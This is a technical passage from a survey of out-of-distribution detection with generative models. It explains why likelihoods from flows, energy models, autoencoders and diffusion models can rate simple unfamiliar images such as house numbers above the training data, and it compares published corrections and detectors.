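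Newer models behave the same way. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained continuous normalizing flows, which gradually turn noise into an image. With low likelihood as the anomaly score, the model trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.105, far worse than guessing, while the model trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.980.

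### A narrow distribution inside a wide one

Zhang and Wischik argue that basic probability predicts this result. Their example is the stuck sensor from the previous section, whose readings are centred on zero like the normal ones but have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. An exact model of the normal readings has the log density

log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2.

The average of x² is 1 for the normal readings and 0.01 for the faulty ones. The mean log density is therefore −0.919 − 0.5 = −1.42 for the model's own data and −0.919 − 0.005 = −0.92 for the faulty readings. (The paper's formula has a plus sign in front of ½ log 2π where there should be a minus, but the constant cancels in the comparison.)

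This gap of 0.495 grows in proportion to the number of independent dimensions. With 3,072 such sensors, the gap is 1,521, while the log density of the normal readings has a standard deviation of only 39. The faulty readings then practically always have the higher density, even though the model is exact.

Nalisnick and colleagues had explained their own result in a similar way. They studied a version of Glow in which f stretches volume equally for every image, and which also rated SVHN as more likely than CIFAR-10. They approximated its log density near the average image by a downward-curving parabola. If two sets of images have the same average, the set with less variance stays closer to the peak and has the higher mean log density. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average image, but SVHN has less variance. Summed over pixels, its variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7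 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. When they reduced the variance of either set by moving its pixel values towards mid-grey, its likelihood rose as predicted. They call the approximation crude, and the calculation applies only to this type of flow.

### High density without any samples

A model can assign a high density to images of house numbers and still never generate one, because a region with a very high density has almost no probability if its volume is small enough. This is common in high-dimensional spaces.

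A standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre. The squared distance of a random draw from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is about √3072, or 55.4, give or take 0.7. Halving this distance raises the density by a factor of about 10^500 but shrinks the volume of the enclosed ball by a factor of 2^3072, or about 10^925. The chance that a draw lands within half the usual distance is therefore below 10^−400.

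Nearly all draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell, its typical set. A distribution's typical set contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy. The Gaussian's centre isn't in the typical set because its density is too high.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that images of house numbers, like that centre, have high density but are almost never sampled. Of the images tested on their FashionMNIST model, an all-black one had the highest density, although nobody had seen the model generate one. The proposal resolves the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't explain why house numbers have a high density when many other images don't.

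### Why simple images have high likelihoods

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute these high ratings to image complexity: the simpler an image is, the higher its likelihood. In one experiment, described by Salehi and colleagues, Serrà's team started from random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, enlarging the result to its original size each time. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler.

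Other results also link likelihood to image complexity. A constant image takes 0.589 bits per dimension under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, far fewer than an image of a house number. Bomatter and colleagues found that likelihood depends strongly on the size of the compressed image file even within CIFAR-10, where photographs with plain backgrounds rank highest. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity has a dramatic effect on likelihood in diffusion models too.

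The mechanism is clearest for normalizing flows such as Glow, which consists largely of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixel values unchanged and uses them to compute a shift t and a scale e^s for each of the others. It adds the shift to the value and multiplies the result by the scale to produce an output z. A large scale raises the likelihood by stretching volume, but it also lowers the likelihood by making z large, unless the shift has already cancelled most of the pixel's value. The likelihood is therefore high when the layer can use the unchanged pixels to predict the others. If its typical prediction error halves, the layer can double the scale and gain one bit of log-likelihood for each value it transforms.

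Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that the layers of a flow trained only on images of clothing accurately predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in both kinds of image. The scales were largest in plain areas, where a pixel surrounded by black pixels is almost certainly black. When the researchers hid half of the image at a time, so that most hidden pixels had no visible neighbours, one layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top half.

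Kirichenko and colleagues also changed the models, which provides stronger evidence than pictures of the models' layers. Detection improved when they restricted the networks that compute s and t, and when they trained flows on high-level image features instead of pixels. They also successfully trained a flow to give one data set a high likelihood and another a low one. So flows can reject house numbers, but maximizing the likelihood of photographs doesn't make them do so.

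Zhang and Wischik describe a related 2021 study that wasn't limited to flows. It found that models restricted to small patches of an image give unfamiliar images about the same likelihood as models of the whole image do. The study concluded from this that familiar and unfamiliar images share local features but differ in larger structure.

Local statistics explain how unfamiliar images get a high density, but not why this happens only to simple ones. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while remaining the same kind of image. Suppose a three-dimensional model has two Gaussian parts. The main part is a sheet with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 10^−7. The other part is far away, has only a millionth of the probability, and is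 a line with standard deviations of 10^−7, 1 and 10^−7. Up to a common factor, the density at the centre of each part is its probability divided by the product of its standard deviations. The density is therefore ten times as high at the centre of the line as at the centre of the sheet, although only one sample in a million comes from the line.

The line can have a high density but little probability because it is thin in one more direction. If the unfamiliar images had more intrinsic dimensions than the training images, a high density would mean a large volume and a lot of probability, and the model would generate such images. Kamkari and colleagues therefore flag an image if either its likelihood or its estimated intrinsic dimension is low. They report that this matches or beats the best earlier methods that used the same flows and diffusion models. They see their account as complementing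 that of Kirichenko and colleagues, which explains why the thin regions of high density contain house numbers.

### How entropy reverses the ranking

A formula that Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022 separates these influences. Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q that of the unfamiliar data and M the model. The mean log likelihood of data from P minus that of data from Q is

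KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

Here H is entropy, and KL(Q‖M) measures the mismatch between Q and the model M as the extra bits needed to encode data from Q with M instead of with an exact model of Q. A large mismatch makes detection easier, but a low entropy of Q makes it harder.

The Glow results show how the terms compare. If we treat each Glow model as exact for its own training distribution, the entropies are 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.057 for SVHN. The mismatch between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 model is 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.332. The formula then gives

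0.332 − 0 + 2.057 − 3.464 = −1.075.

The CIFAR-10 model fits images of house numbers worse than a model trained on house numbers does, by about 1,020 bits per image. But house numbers are simpler than photographs by about 4,300 bits, so the CIFAR-10 model still rates them as more likely than the photographs it was trained on.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested this by adding random noise only to the SVHN images, which show house numbers. The noise raises their entropy, and the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose towards 1 as the noise increased. This can't be done in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which images are house numbers. Kim and Yoon's method instead adds more noise to images that look less like the training images, with similarity measured by a network pretrained on a large image collection. The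 method worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. In that version the flow can only measure the strength of the noise, so the detection must come from the pretrained network.

The formula also applies to tables of measurements, but reversals should be less common there. A reversal requires unfamiliar data that has lower entropy than the normal data and still fits the model fairly well. Photographs of different things often meet both conditions, since they share the same local regularities and some are much plainer than others. The columns of a table usually have no regularity as general as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and an anomaly is often extreme in at least one column. The stuck sensor is an exception. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that Bishop's low-density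 rule had worked on a fifth class of data described by only 16 features, but add that this may have been a coincidence.

### Corrections that supply a reference distribution

A modeller who knew that the anomalies would be house numbers could divide each image's density under the SVHN model by its density under the CIFAR-10 model. For house numbers, the log of this ratio would average the 1,020 bits above. Without that knowledge, the modeller needs a substitute for the SVHN model. Each of the corrections to image models that Zhang and Wischik recast as likelihood ratios provides one.

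In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Jie Ren and colleagues train a second model, the background model, on data they have randomly altered in a way that should destroy its meaning but preserve its background. If each model's density is a product of a factor for meaning and a factor for background, and the two background factors are about equal, they cancel in the ratio of the densities and leave only the factors for meaning. On DNA sequences, using this ratio as the score raised the AUROC to 0.755. It also made the score much less sensitive to the share of the bases G and C, a background statistic.

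Serrà and colleagues score an image x by log₂ p(x) + L(x), where L(x) is its length in bits after compression with an ordinary file compressor. A low score indicates an anomaly. This is a likelihood ratio whose reference density is proportional to 2^(−L(x)), so an image that compresses to one bit less is twice as probable under the reference. For example, if a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 6 as a compressed file, it scores 2.5 bits per dimension. If a house number takes 2.4 and 4, it scores 1.6, so it is more anomalous than the photograph even though the model gives it a higher likelihood.

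The 2021 study of local features uses a patch-based model of the training data as the reference. Dividing the full model's density by the patch model's cancels the local features and leaves the larger structure.

None of these references requires real anomalies. One comes from altered training data, another from the design of a compressor, and the third from the original training data and a deliberately limited network. But each contains an assumption about what normal and anomalous images have in common. Zhang and Wischik suggest instead defining the meaning of the normal data as whatever features the reference lacks. This makes the problem precise, but a poor reference then gives a poor definition.

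### Tests without a reference distribution

A typicality test checks whether an input's density is unusually high or low for the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 version compares the average of −log p(x) over a batch of inputs with the average over the training set. It flags the batch if the difference is larger than almost all the differences for random batches of held-out normal data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones, but only about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

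The test fails if unfamiliar images have the usual density. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, so the test couldn't distinguish them even in large batches. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 other classes.

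DoSE, a method from Morningstar and colleagues, tests single images using several statistics. For a flow, these can be log p(x), log p(z) and the volume term. DoSE fits a density to each statistic over the training images and flags an image if its values are rare. This is again a threshold on a density, so by the previous section's argument it implicitly assumes that anomalies are spread uniformly, but over three statistics instead of 3,072 pixel values.

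Bomatter and colleagues' 2026 method, SITN, tests z rather than the likelihood. If a flow is accurate, the 3,072 numbers in z for a normal image should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. SITN checks whether the values follow that Gaussian. It also checks for repeating patterns by splitting z into frequencies. For independent noise, the standard deviation of the power across frequencies should equal its mean, while patterns concentrate the power in a few frequencies and raise the standard deviation. SITN compares both results with those from held-out normal images and uses the more extreme one as the anomaly score.

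They compared these methods, along with Serrà and colleagues' correction, using the same flow for each training set. The figures are AUROCs for single images:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
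| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The complexity correction fixes the best-known failure but worsens results for the model trained on faces. Serrà and colleagues hadn't reported results for models trained on SVHN or CelebA. The correction likely fails for the face-trained model because a compressor is a poor model of images, and worse for some kinds of image than others, so the correction adds its own errors to the score.

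Typicality and DoSE never make the ranking much worse, but they score below 0.5 when CIFAR-10 is the normal data and faces are the unfamiliar data. They also rate CIFAR-10 photographs with very plain backgrounds as the most anomalous images, because CIFAR-10 covers a wide range of likelihoods.

SITN does best in five of the six cases, though these are its inventors' own results. Its theory doesn't guarantee this success, because an exact flow must map normal images as a group to Gaussian noise but needn't map a single unfamiliar image to noise that looks unusual. Le Lan and Dinh's rotation, described earlier, can exchange a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution, so an equally exact flow could map a house number to ordinary noise. SITN therefore depends on the fact that trained networks tend to leave traces of an unfamiliar image in z. In 2020, Kirichenko and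 colleagues could make out the edges of digits in the output of a flow trained on clothing. Such traces also cause SITN's main errors, because plain backgrounds remain visible in z even for some CIFAR-10 photographs.

For tables, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use more than a single likelihood. Their model contains many smaller distributions, each over a subset of the columns. Their test compares a batch's average likelihood under each distribution with the value the model predicts. They report better detection than with the overall likelihood or typicality, on tables and MNIST. The test works only on batches of discrete data.

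### Whether the model or the question is at fault

With the stuck sensor, the model is exact, so the fault must lie in the question.

House numbers are a harder case because CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. Its true density at a picture of a house number should be close to zero, so an exact model would easily reject such pictures. In a 2021 paper cited by Bomatter and colleagues, Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath make this objection to the typical-set explanation and blame estimation error instead.

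The model is probably wrong about house numbers, but the error can be extremely small. Suppose we had an exact model of CIFAR-10 and mixed in a share δ of the Glow model trained on SVHN. House numbers would then have δ times the density that the SVHN model gives them. The SVHN model gives them 2.057 bits per dimension, so to match the 2.389 observed with the CIFAR-10 model, δ would have to be 2^(−0.332 × 3072), or about 10^−307. This mixture would rate house numbers as far more likely than photographs, yet it would generate a house number only about once in 10^307 images. Its log likelihood on CIFAR-10 would be only about 10^−307 below that of the exact model, so no training or test set of photographs could reveal the error.

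This is the same problem as the patch in the first premise. Training on more photographs wouldn't fix it, and neither would raising the likelihood the model gives them. A different architecture might, since Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the architecture influences where the model puts stray density. But the main fault is scoring images by density, because misplacing only 10^−307 of the probability then gives house numbers an advantage of 3,300 bits.

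The second premise therefore holds for raw likelihoods on images, especially when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training data. It doesn't follow that the model must be trained on other data as well. SITN's flow was trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs and still separated them from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.946, although its AUROC for celebrity faces was only 0.671.

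## Energy models, autoencoders and diffusion models as descriptions of the surrounding region

Fitting a density to photographs barely constrains what the model does on other inputs. Energy-based models, normalized autoencoders and diffusion models also train on points outside the data set. These points come from sampling the model or adding noise to the data, so nobody has to collect anomalies. How much of the surrounding region the training covers depends on where these points fall.

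### Lowering the energy at the data and raising it elsewhere

An energy-based model is a network that turns an input x into a single number, its energy E(x). The density is

p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is the total of e^(−E) over the whole input space, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Low energy means high density. As Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, points out, the network can have any architecture, whereas a normalizing flow has to be invertible. The drawback is that nobody can compute Z for images.

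Training can do without it. The loss at a data point x is −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to the network's weights is minus the average derivative of E over the model's own distribution. The gradient of the loss therefore has two terms:

(average of ∇E over the data) − (average of ∇E over samples from the model).

A training step moves against this gradient, so it lowers the energy at the data and raises it at points sampled from the model. The two effects cancel once the model's samples are distributed like the data.

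Suppose the input space has only four cells, the data fall equally often in A and B, and the model can adjust each cell's energy separately. With a step size of 1, each energy changes by the model's share of samples minus the data's share:

| Cell | Share of data | Energy before | Energy after, exact sampling | Energy after, if the sampler never reaches C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 0 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
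| B | 50% | 0 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| D | 0% | 2 | 2.04 | 2.06 |

The model puts 32% of its probability on the empty cell C. Training with exact sampling corrects this by raising the energy there. If the sampler never reaches C, the energy there stays at 0, and C still looks almost as normal as the data.

Samplers for images often miss low-energy regions far from the data. Langevin dynamics, a common sampler, starts at a point in the input space and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy plus a small random step. To get from one low-energy region to another, it has to cross the high energies in between. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, tested Langevin dynamics on a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane, with 80% of the probability centred on (5, 5) and 20% on (−5, −5). The density halfway between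 them is less than 2 × 10^−11 times that at the higher peak. Even with the exact gradients, the sampler drew from the two peaks in the wrong proportions. By the same reasoning, a sampler that starts at the data will rarely find a low-energy region of anomalies if high energies separate it from the data.

A perfect sampler doesn't solve the problem either. The two-term gradient is the gradient of the likelihood, so perfect sampling only makes the energy model as good as a model fitted by exact maximum likelihood. The mixture from the previous section gave house numbers a far higher density than photographs, yet generated one only about once in 10^307 images. A perfect sampler would produce them equally rarely, so training would never raise their energy. Short sampling runs that start from random noise may correct more of these regions, because they stop in any low-energy region they reach,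 however improbable, but the energies then no longer correspond exactly to a density.

Elflein tested energy models on tabular and image data and found that, despite their flexibility, they detected unfamiliar inputs no better than other density models on most data sets.

### Energy scores from ordinary classifiers

The energy score that many detectors read off an ordinary classifier has a similar formula but a different origin. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give it as

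E(x) = −log Σₖ e^(ℓₖ(x)),

where ℓₖ(x) is the logit for class k. Like the highest logit, this score can distinguish inputs that have the same softmax probabilities.

But classifier training doesn't determine this energy. If we add the same amount c(x) to all the logits of an input x, the softmax probabilities and the training loss stay the same, while the energy falls by c(x). We could choose a different c(x) for every image, including the training images, and so give them any energies we liked. A real classifier's energies come from its architecture and the course of its training, and no term in its loss raises the energy away from the data.

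Energy scores can still be useful. In Jaziri and colleagues' tests, the energy score had an average AUROC of 0.819 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, but only 0.506 with ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs. The highest logit gave the same averages to three decimal places. The two scores are close because the negative energy exceeds the highest logit by at most the log of the number of classes, or 2.3 for ten classes.

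Elflein credits Will Grathwohl and colleagues with showing that a classifier can also be treated and trained as an energy model. Such hybrids add the term missing from ordinary classifier training, but they also bring in the sampling problem of energy models.

### Autoencoders and failed reconstruction

An autoencoder compresses an input with one network, the encoder, and rebuilds it with another, the decoder. Training minimizes the squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction r(x), and the same difference serves as the anomaly score. The hope is that a network trained only on normal inputs will reconstruct anomalies badly.

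Suppose the normal data are points in the plane with two equal coordinates between −1 and 1, and the encoder can pass only one number to the decoder. The simplest solution is to pass the position along the diagonal. The decoder then reconstructs the anomaly (1, −1) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2. But it reconstructs the anomaly (100, 100) perfectly, because that point also lies on the diagonal. Training minimizes error on the data without requiring large errors elsewhere, and this solution has zero error along the entire line.

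Some detectors therefore also check how far the encoded number is from those of normal inputs, which would catch (100, 100). This check doesn't help if an anomaly's encoded number is close to those of normal inputs.

An image autoencoder can often reconstruct a much wider range of inputs than intended. A network can compress photographs of insects by learning that neighbouring pixels have similar colours and that edges are mostly continuous, but both facts also hold for photographs of house numbers. Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, note that powerful decoders often reconstruct simple anomalies well, even when their content is novel. In the extreme case, an autoencoder with enough capacity copies every input, which minimizes the training loss but detects no anomalies. A tighter limit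 on the code makes copying harder, but it also raises the error on complicated normal images, and simple anomalies may still be reconstructed well.

In 2021, Sangwoong Yoon, Yung-Kyun Noh and Frank Park proposed the normalized autoencoder as a remedy. It treats the reconstruction error as the energy of an energy-based model and is trained with the two-term gradient. In the example above, the energy is 0 along the whole diagonal, so the model's samples spread far beyond the data, and training raises the reconstruction error at those samples. A network that copied every input would have the same energy everywhere, so its samples would come from all over the input space and training would penalize the copying.

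The method starts its sampling runs from decoder outputs to find anomalies that the autoencoder reconstructs well, because any input with a small reconstruction error must lie close to a possible decoder output. However, the method corrects only the regions its sampler reaches.

### Why diffusion models train on noisy data

Diffusion models avoid sampling from the model during training. They learn the gradient of the log density with respect to the input, rather than the density itself. At every point x, this gradient points in the direction in which log p(x) rises fastest. Researchers call it the score, though it isn't an anomaly score. The normalizing constant Z doesn't depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient.

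The obvious way to learn the arrows is to minimize the network's average squared error against the true arrows over the data. Song and Ermon explain that this loss can be rewritten so that it doesn't require the true arrows. But because the average is over the data, errors in an empty region don't affect the loss. When they trained a network this way on the mixture of two Gaussians, its arrows were reliable only close to the two centres. Images cause a further problem if they lie on a thin surface within the space of pixel values, since the gradient isn't defined there. On CIFAR-10, the training loss fluctuated irregularly, but it converged once Song and Ermon added noise too faint to see.

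Their solution was to add much stronger noise as well. This puts training points in the gaps. In denoising score matching, the developer takes a data point x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get y, and trains a network to recover x. The best possible guess D(y) is the average of all the data points that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. This guess also gives the arrow at y:

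gradient of the log density of the noisy data = (D(y) − y) / σ².

Suppose a sensor has only two normal readings, −1 and 1, which are equally common, and Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to them. A noisy value y is e^(2y/σ²) times as likely to have come from 1 as from −1, so the guess with the smallest expected squared error is D(y) = tanh(y/σ²), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

With σ = 0.1, the chance that a noisy copy of a normal reading lands beyond 3 is about 10^−89, so the network never trains near a faulty reading of 3 and its output there could be anything. With σ = 1, about 1.1% of the copies land beyond 3, so the network can learn that D(3) is about 0.995. This gives an arrow of −2.0, which points back towards the data.

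Strong noise also hides detail. With σ = 2, the best guess for y = 1 is only 0.24, because that value could easily have come from either reading. Song and Ermon therefore train one network on many noise levels and give it the noise level as an input. Strong noise trains the network on points far from the data, while weak noise preserves detail near the data.

### Points that the noise never reaches

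With noise of σ = 1, fewer than one noisy copy in 10^19 lands beyond a reading of 10, so Song and Ermon's argument about empty regions applies at 10 just as it did at 3 with the weaker noise. A larger σ would put copies near 10, which solves the problem in one dimension.

It works much less well for images. Suppose a photograph and a picture of a house number differ by 0.25 in a typical pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 3,072 pixel values, the distance between them is 0.25 × √3072, or about 13.9. Noise with σ = 1, which is as large as the full range of brightness, moves the photograph about 55 units but almost never brings it closer to the house number. The chance that the noisy photograph ends up nearer to the house number than to the original is about 2 in a trillion. With σ = 10 the chance is about one in four, but noise that strong overwhelms both images.

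Training covers photographs with added noise and, at very high noise levels, almost pure noise. It doesn't cover a house number with a little noise, which is the kind of input a detector gives the network when it adds noise to a suspicious image. The network's output then depends on how it generalises. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that a denoiser trained only on celebrity faces produces plausible reconstructions of house numbers. This ability to remove noise from unfamiliar images makes failed reconstruction a poor sign of an anomaly.

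The arrows also lose information about how common each kind of input is. If two groups of data don't overlap, the arrows inside one group are the same whether that group holds 80% of the probability or 10^−307 of it, because multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change the gradient of its logarithm. Song and Ermon showed that samplers can recover the proportions by starting with strong noise, where the groups merge, and reducing it gradually. A detector that uses only weak noise can't recover them.

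### When an anomaly is easier to denoise than the data

Even a perfect denoiser can reconstruct anomalies better than normal inputs. In the sensor example, suppose a fault produces a reading of 0, halfway between the two normal ones. The detector adds noise to a reading, applies the best denoiser for normal readings, and measures the squared difference from the original:

| Noise σ | Error, normal reading | Error, faulty reading | Uncertainty, normal reading | Uncertainty, faulty reading |
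| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With weak noise, the denoiser moves the faulty reading to −1 or 1 and makes a large error. With strong noise, the denoiser can't determine which normal reading an input came from, so it outputs a value near their average, 0. The faulty reading then has a smaller error than the normal readings. Javid and colleagues prove the same reversal for data on two parallel sheets with anomalies on the plane midway between them.

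They also derive a general formula for the mean error on anomalies minus the mean error on normal data, which is the sum of two terms. The first is the mean error on anomalies of a denoiser designed for them, minus the mean error on normal data of a denoiser designed for normal data. The second is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy anomalies, which is never negative. For the faulty reading at σ = 2, the terms are −0.80 and 0.17. The formula closely resembles the one for likelihoods in the previous section, with the mean errors in the first term replacing entropies.

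To test it on images, Javid and colleagues trained a denoiser on SVHN house numbers and compared it with denoisers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. House numbers were much easier to denoise than photographs, and the mismatch between the denoisers offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, so the photograph denoisers made smaller errors on house numbers than on photographs. Reconstruction error is therefore biased toward simple images, the same bias that makes likelihoods unreliable.

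Some detectors based on reconstruction do better. In the same paper's comparison, a 2023 method by Mark Graham and colleagues separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944. It combines pixel errors at many noise levels with a perceptual distance, which compares the features a separate network extracts from each image.

Another possible approach uses the last two columns of the table, which give the variance of the normal readings that could have produced the noisy value, averaged over the noise. This variance is higher for the faulty reading at all three noise levels, including those where the error is misleading. One can measure it by changing the noisy input slightly and seeing how much D changes, because the variance is σ² times the slope of D.

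### Following an image to noise

A diffusion model can also turn an image into noise along a deterministic path, using the network's predictions to choose each step. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) uses the shape of this path to detect anomalies. Its method, DiffPath, records the network's output at each step and adds up either the squared sizes of the outputs, which measure how fast the path moves, or the squared sizes of their changes over time, which approximate how much it bends. It then fits a kernel density to these totals for normal images and flags images with unusual totals.

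Heng and colleagues tested detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.091 when they used likelihood as the score. Their method, DiffPath, used a single model trained on ImageNet and reached 0.856 with the speed of the diffusion path as the score and 0.965 with its curvature. That model was not trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, so DiffPath needs no new network when the normal data change.

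The theory only loosely supports DiffPath. Heng and colleagues prove that the average difference between two distributions' arrows along the path measures how far apart the distributions are, but DiffPath compares only the sizes of the arrows. In their Gaussian example, the statistic is proportional to the distance between the distribution's centre and the origin. Two Gaussians centred 5 units from the origin on opposite sides therefore have the same statistic, even though their centres are 10 units apart. A version with six statistics combines speed and bending, which makes such coincidences less likely.

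When Javid and colleagues reran DiffPath, it scored 1.000 with celebrity faces as the normal data and CIFAR-10 photographs as the anomalies, but only 0.729 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With SVHN as the normal data and faces as the anomalies, it scored 0.328, which is worse than random guessing.

Graber and colleagues applied a similar idea to drug discovery. They trained a diffusion model on three-dimensional structures of small molecules bound to proteins, leaving out seven protein families. The model assigned one of these families, the α-carbonic anhydrases, a higher likelihood than it assigned the training data, apparently because their complexes contain few atoms. Graber's team then added 18 statistics of each structure's path, such as how much it wanders and how abruptly it changes speed. With these, the AUROC was 0.951 for the α-carbonic anhydrases but only 0.639 for a family of transporter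 proteins. Several other detectors used features from a separate network that predicts how strongly the molecules bind, and the best of them reached 0.919 on the transporters.

This result is weaker evidence for path shapes than it appears, because the detector uses real anomalies as its reference. It fits one density to the statistics of normal structures and another to those of unfamiliar ones, then uses the likelihood ratio between them.

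Graber and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to take longer, more erratic paths, since the network has had no training where those paths lead. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) reports the opposite for flow matching, a related method that learns to carry noise to data directly. Without an extra training term, its networks send unfamiliar inputs along straight, efficient paths like those of valid data. The paper attributes this to the smoothness of the networks, and its method adds a training term to make such paths diverge. In the paper's comparison, DiffPath did well when it used diffusion models, with AUROCs between 0.863 and 0.993. Whether an anomaly takes an erratic or a straight path thus seems to depend on how a particular kind of network extrapolates, which is the sort of assumption the first premise describes.

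### Densities of features instead of pixels

Density models might assign higher density to plain images because they are trained on pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this by training a diffusion model on the feature vectors of an ordinary image classifier and using the diffusion model's density as the score.

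For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.933, so the reversal disappeared. But the distance to the nearest training examples in the same feature space gave 0.927, which suggests that the features account for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10 overall, the density did about as well as leading detectors. On anomalies that resembled the normal photographs, its AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.692 for a single Gaussian fitted to the same features.

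The ranking changed on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes. The diffusion density's AUROC for similar anomalies was 0.522, close to guessing, while the Gaussian reached 0.709 and a score based on softmax probabilities reached 0.837. The diffusion model took about 19 hours to train on a graphics processor, and the Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed more training. They may be right, but a user with no labelled anomalies would have had difficulty noticing that it performed poorly.

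A score that doesn't use the density worked better. It adds strong noise to the features, measures how well the model predicts that noise under each of the classifier's five most probable classes, and checks whether one class stands out. It reached 0.809 for similar anomalies on ImageNet-200, though it relies on the classifier to propose the classes.

### Several statistics at once

Jaziri and colleagues argue that a single number per input is not enough for anomaly detection. For almost any statistic that assigns the same value to different inputs, they construct distributions that differ from that of the normal data but produce exactly the same values. Their method, DISC, adds noise to an image at several levels, denoises it, and compares the noisy and denoised versions by pixel error, perceptual distance, local structure, texture and frequency content. An isolation forest fitted to normal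 images then converts these measurements into an anomaly score.

With ImageNet as the normal data, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best classifier-based detector. With CIFAR-10, DISC scored 0.826. A diffusion model that used only reconstruction error scored 0.753, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the known classes relative to their spread, scored 0.842. On tables of measurements, DISC averaged 0.86, compared with 0.84 for a similar detector that used only reconstruction error.

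DISC is more useful for telling kinds of anomaly apart, such as a flipped image, a partly blacked-out one and a butterfly. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small classifier on DISC's output for labelled examples of each kind, and it identified the right kind 62% of the time with ImageNet as the normal data. The same classifier was right 34% of the time when it received the combined scores of all the classifier-based detectors instead. An ecologist might want this distinction in order to retake blurred photographs and send those of unknown species to an entomologist.

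The theoretical argument also applies to lists of statistics, however. Even 50 statistics take the same values on many different images, so the same construction produces distributions that they can't distinguish. A longer list leaves fewer blind spots, but choosing the statistics requires some idea of what anomalies look like. Jaziri and colleagues make this point too, and recommend choosing statistics to suit the shifts that matter in each application.

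### Combining reconstruction error with sensitivity

Javid and colleagues' detector, DUO, uses the uncertainty that remains when reconstruction error is misleading. It adds noise to an image, perturbs the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, and measures how much the features in one of the denoiser's hidden layers change. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of this sensitivity and the reconstruction error.

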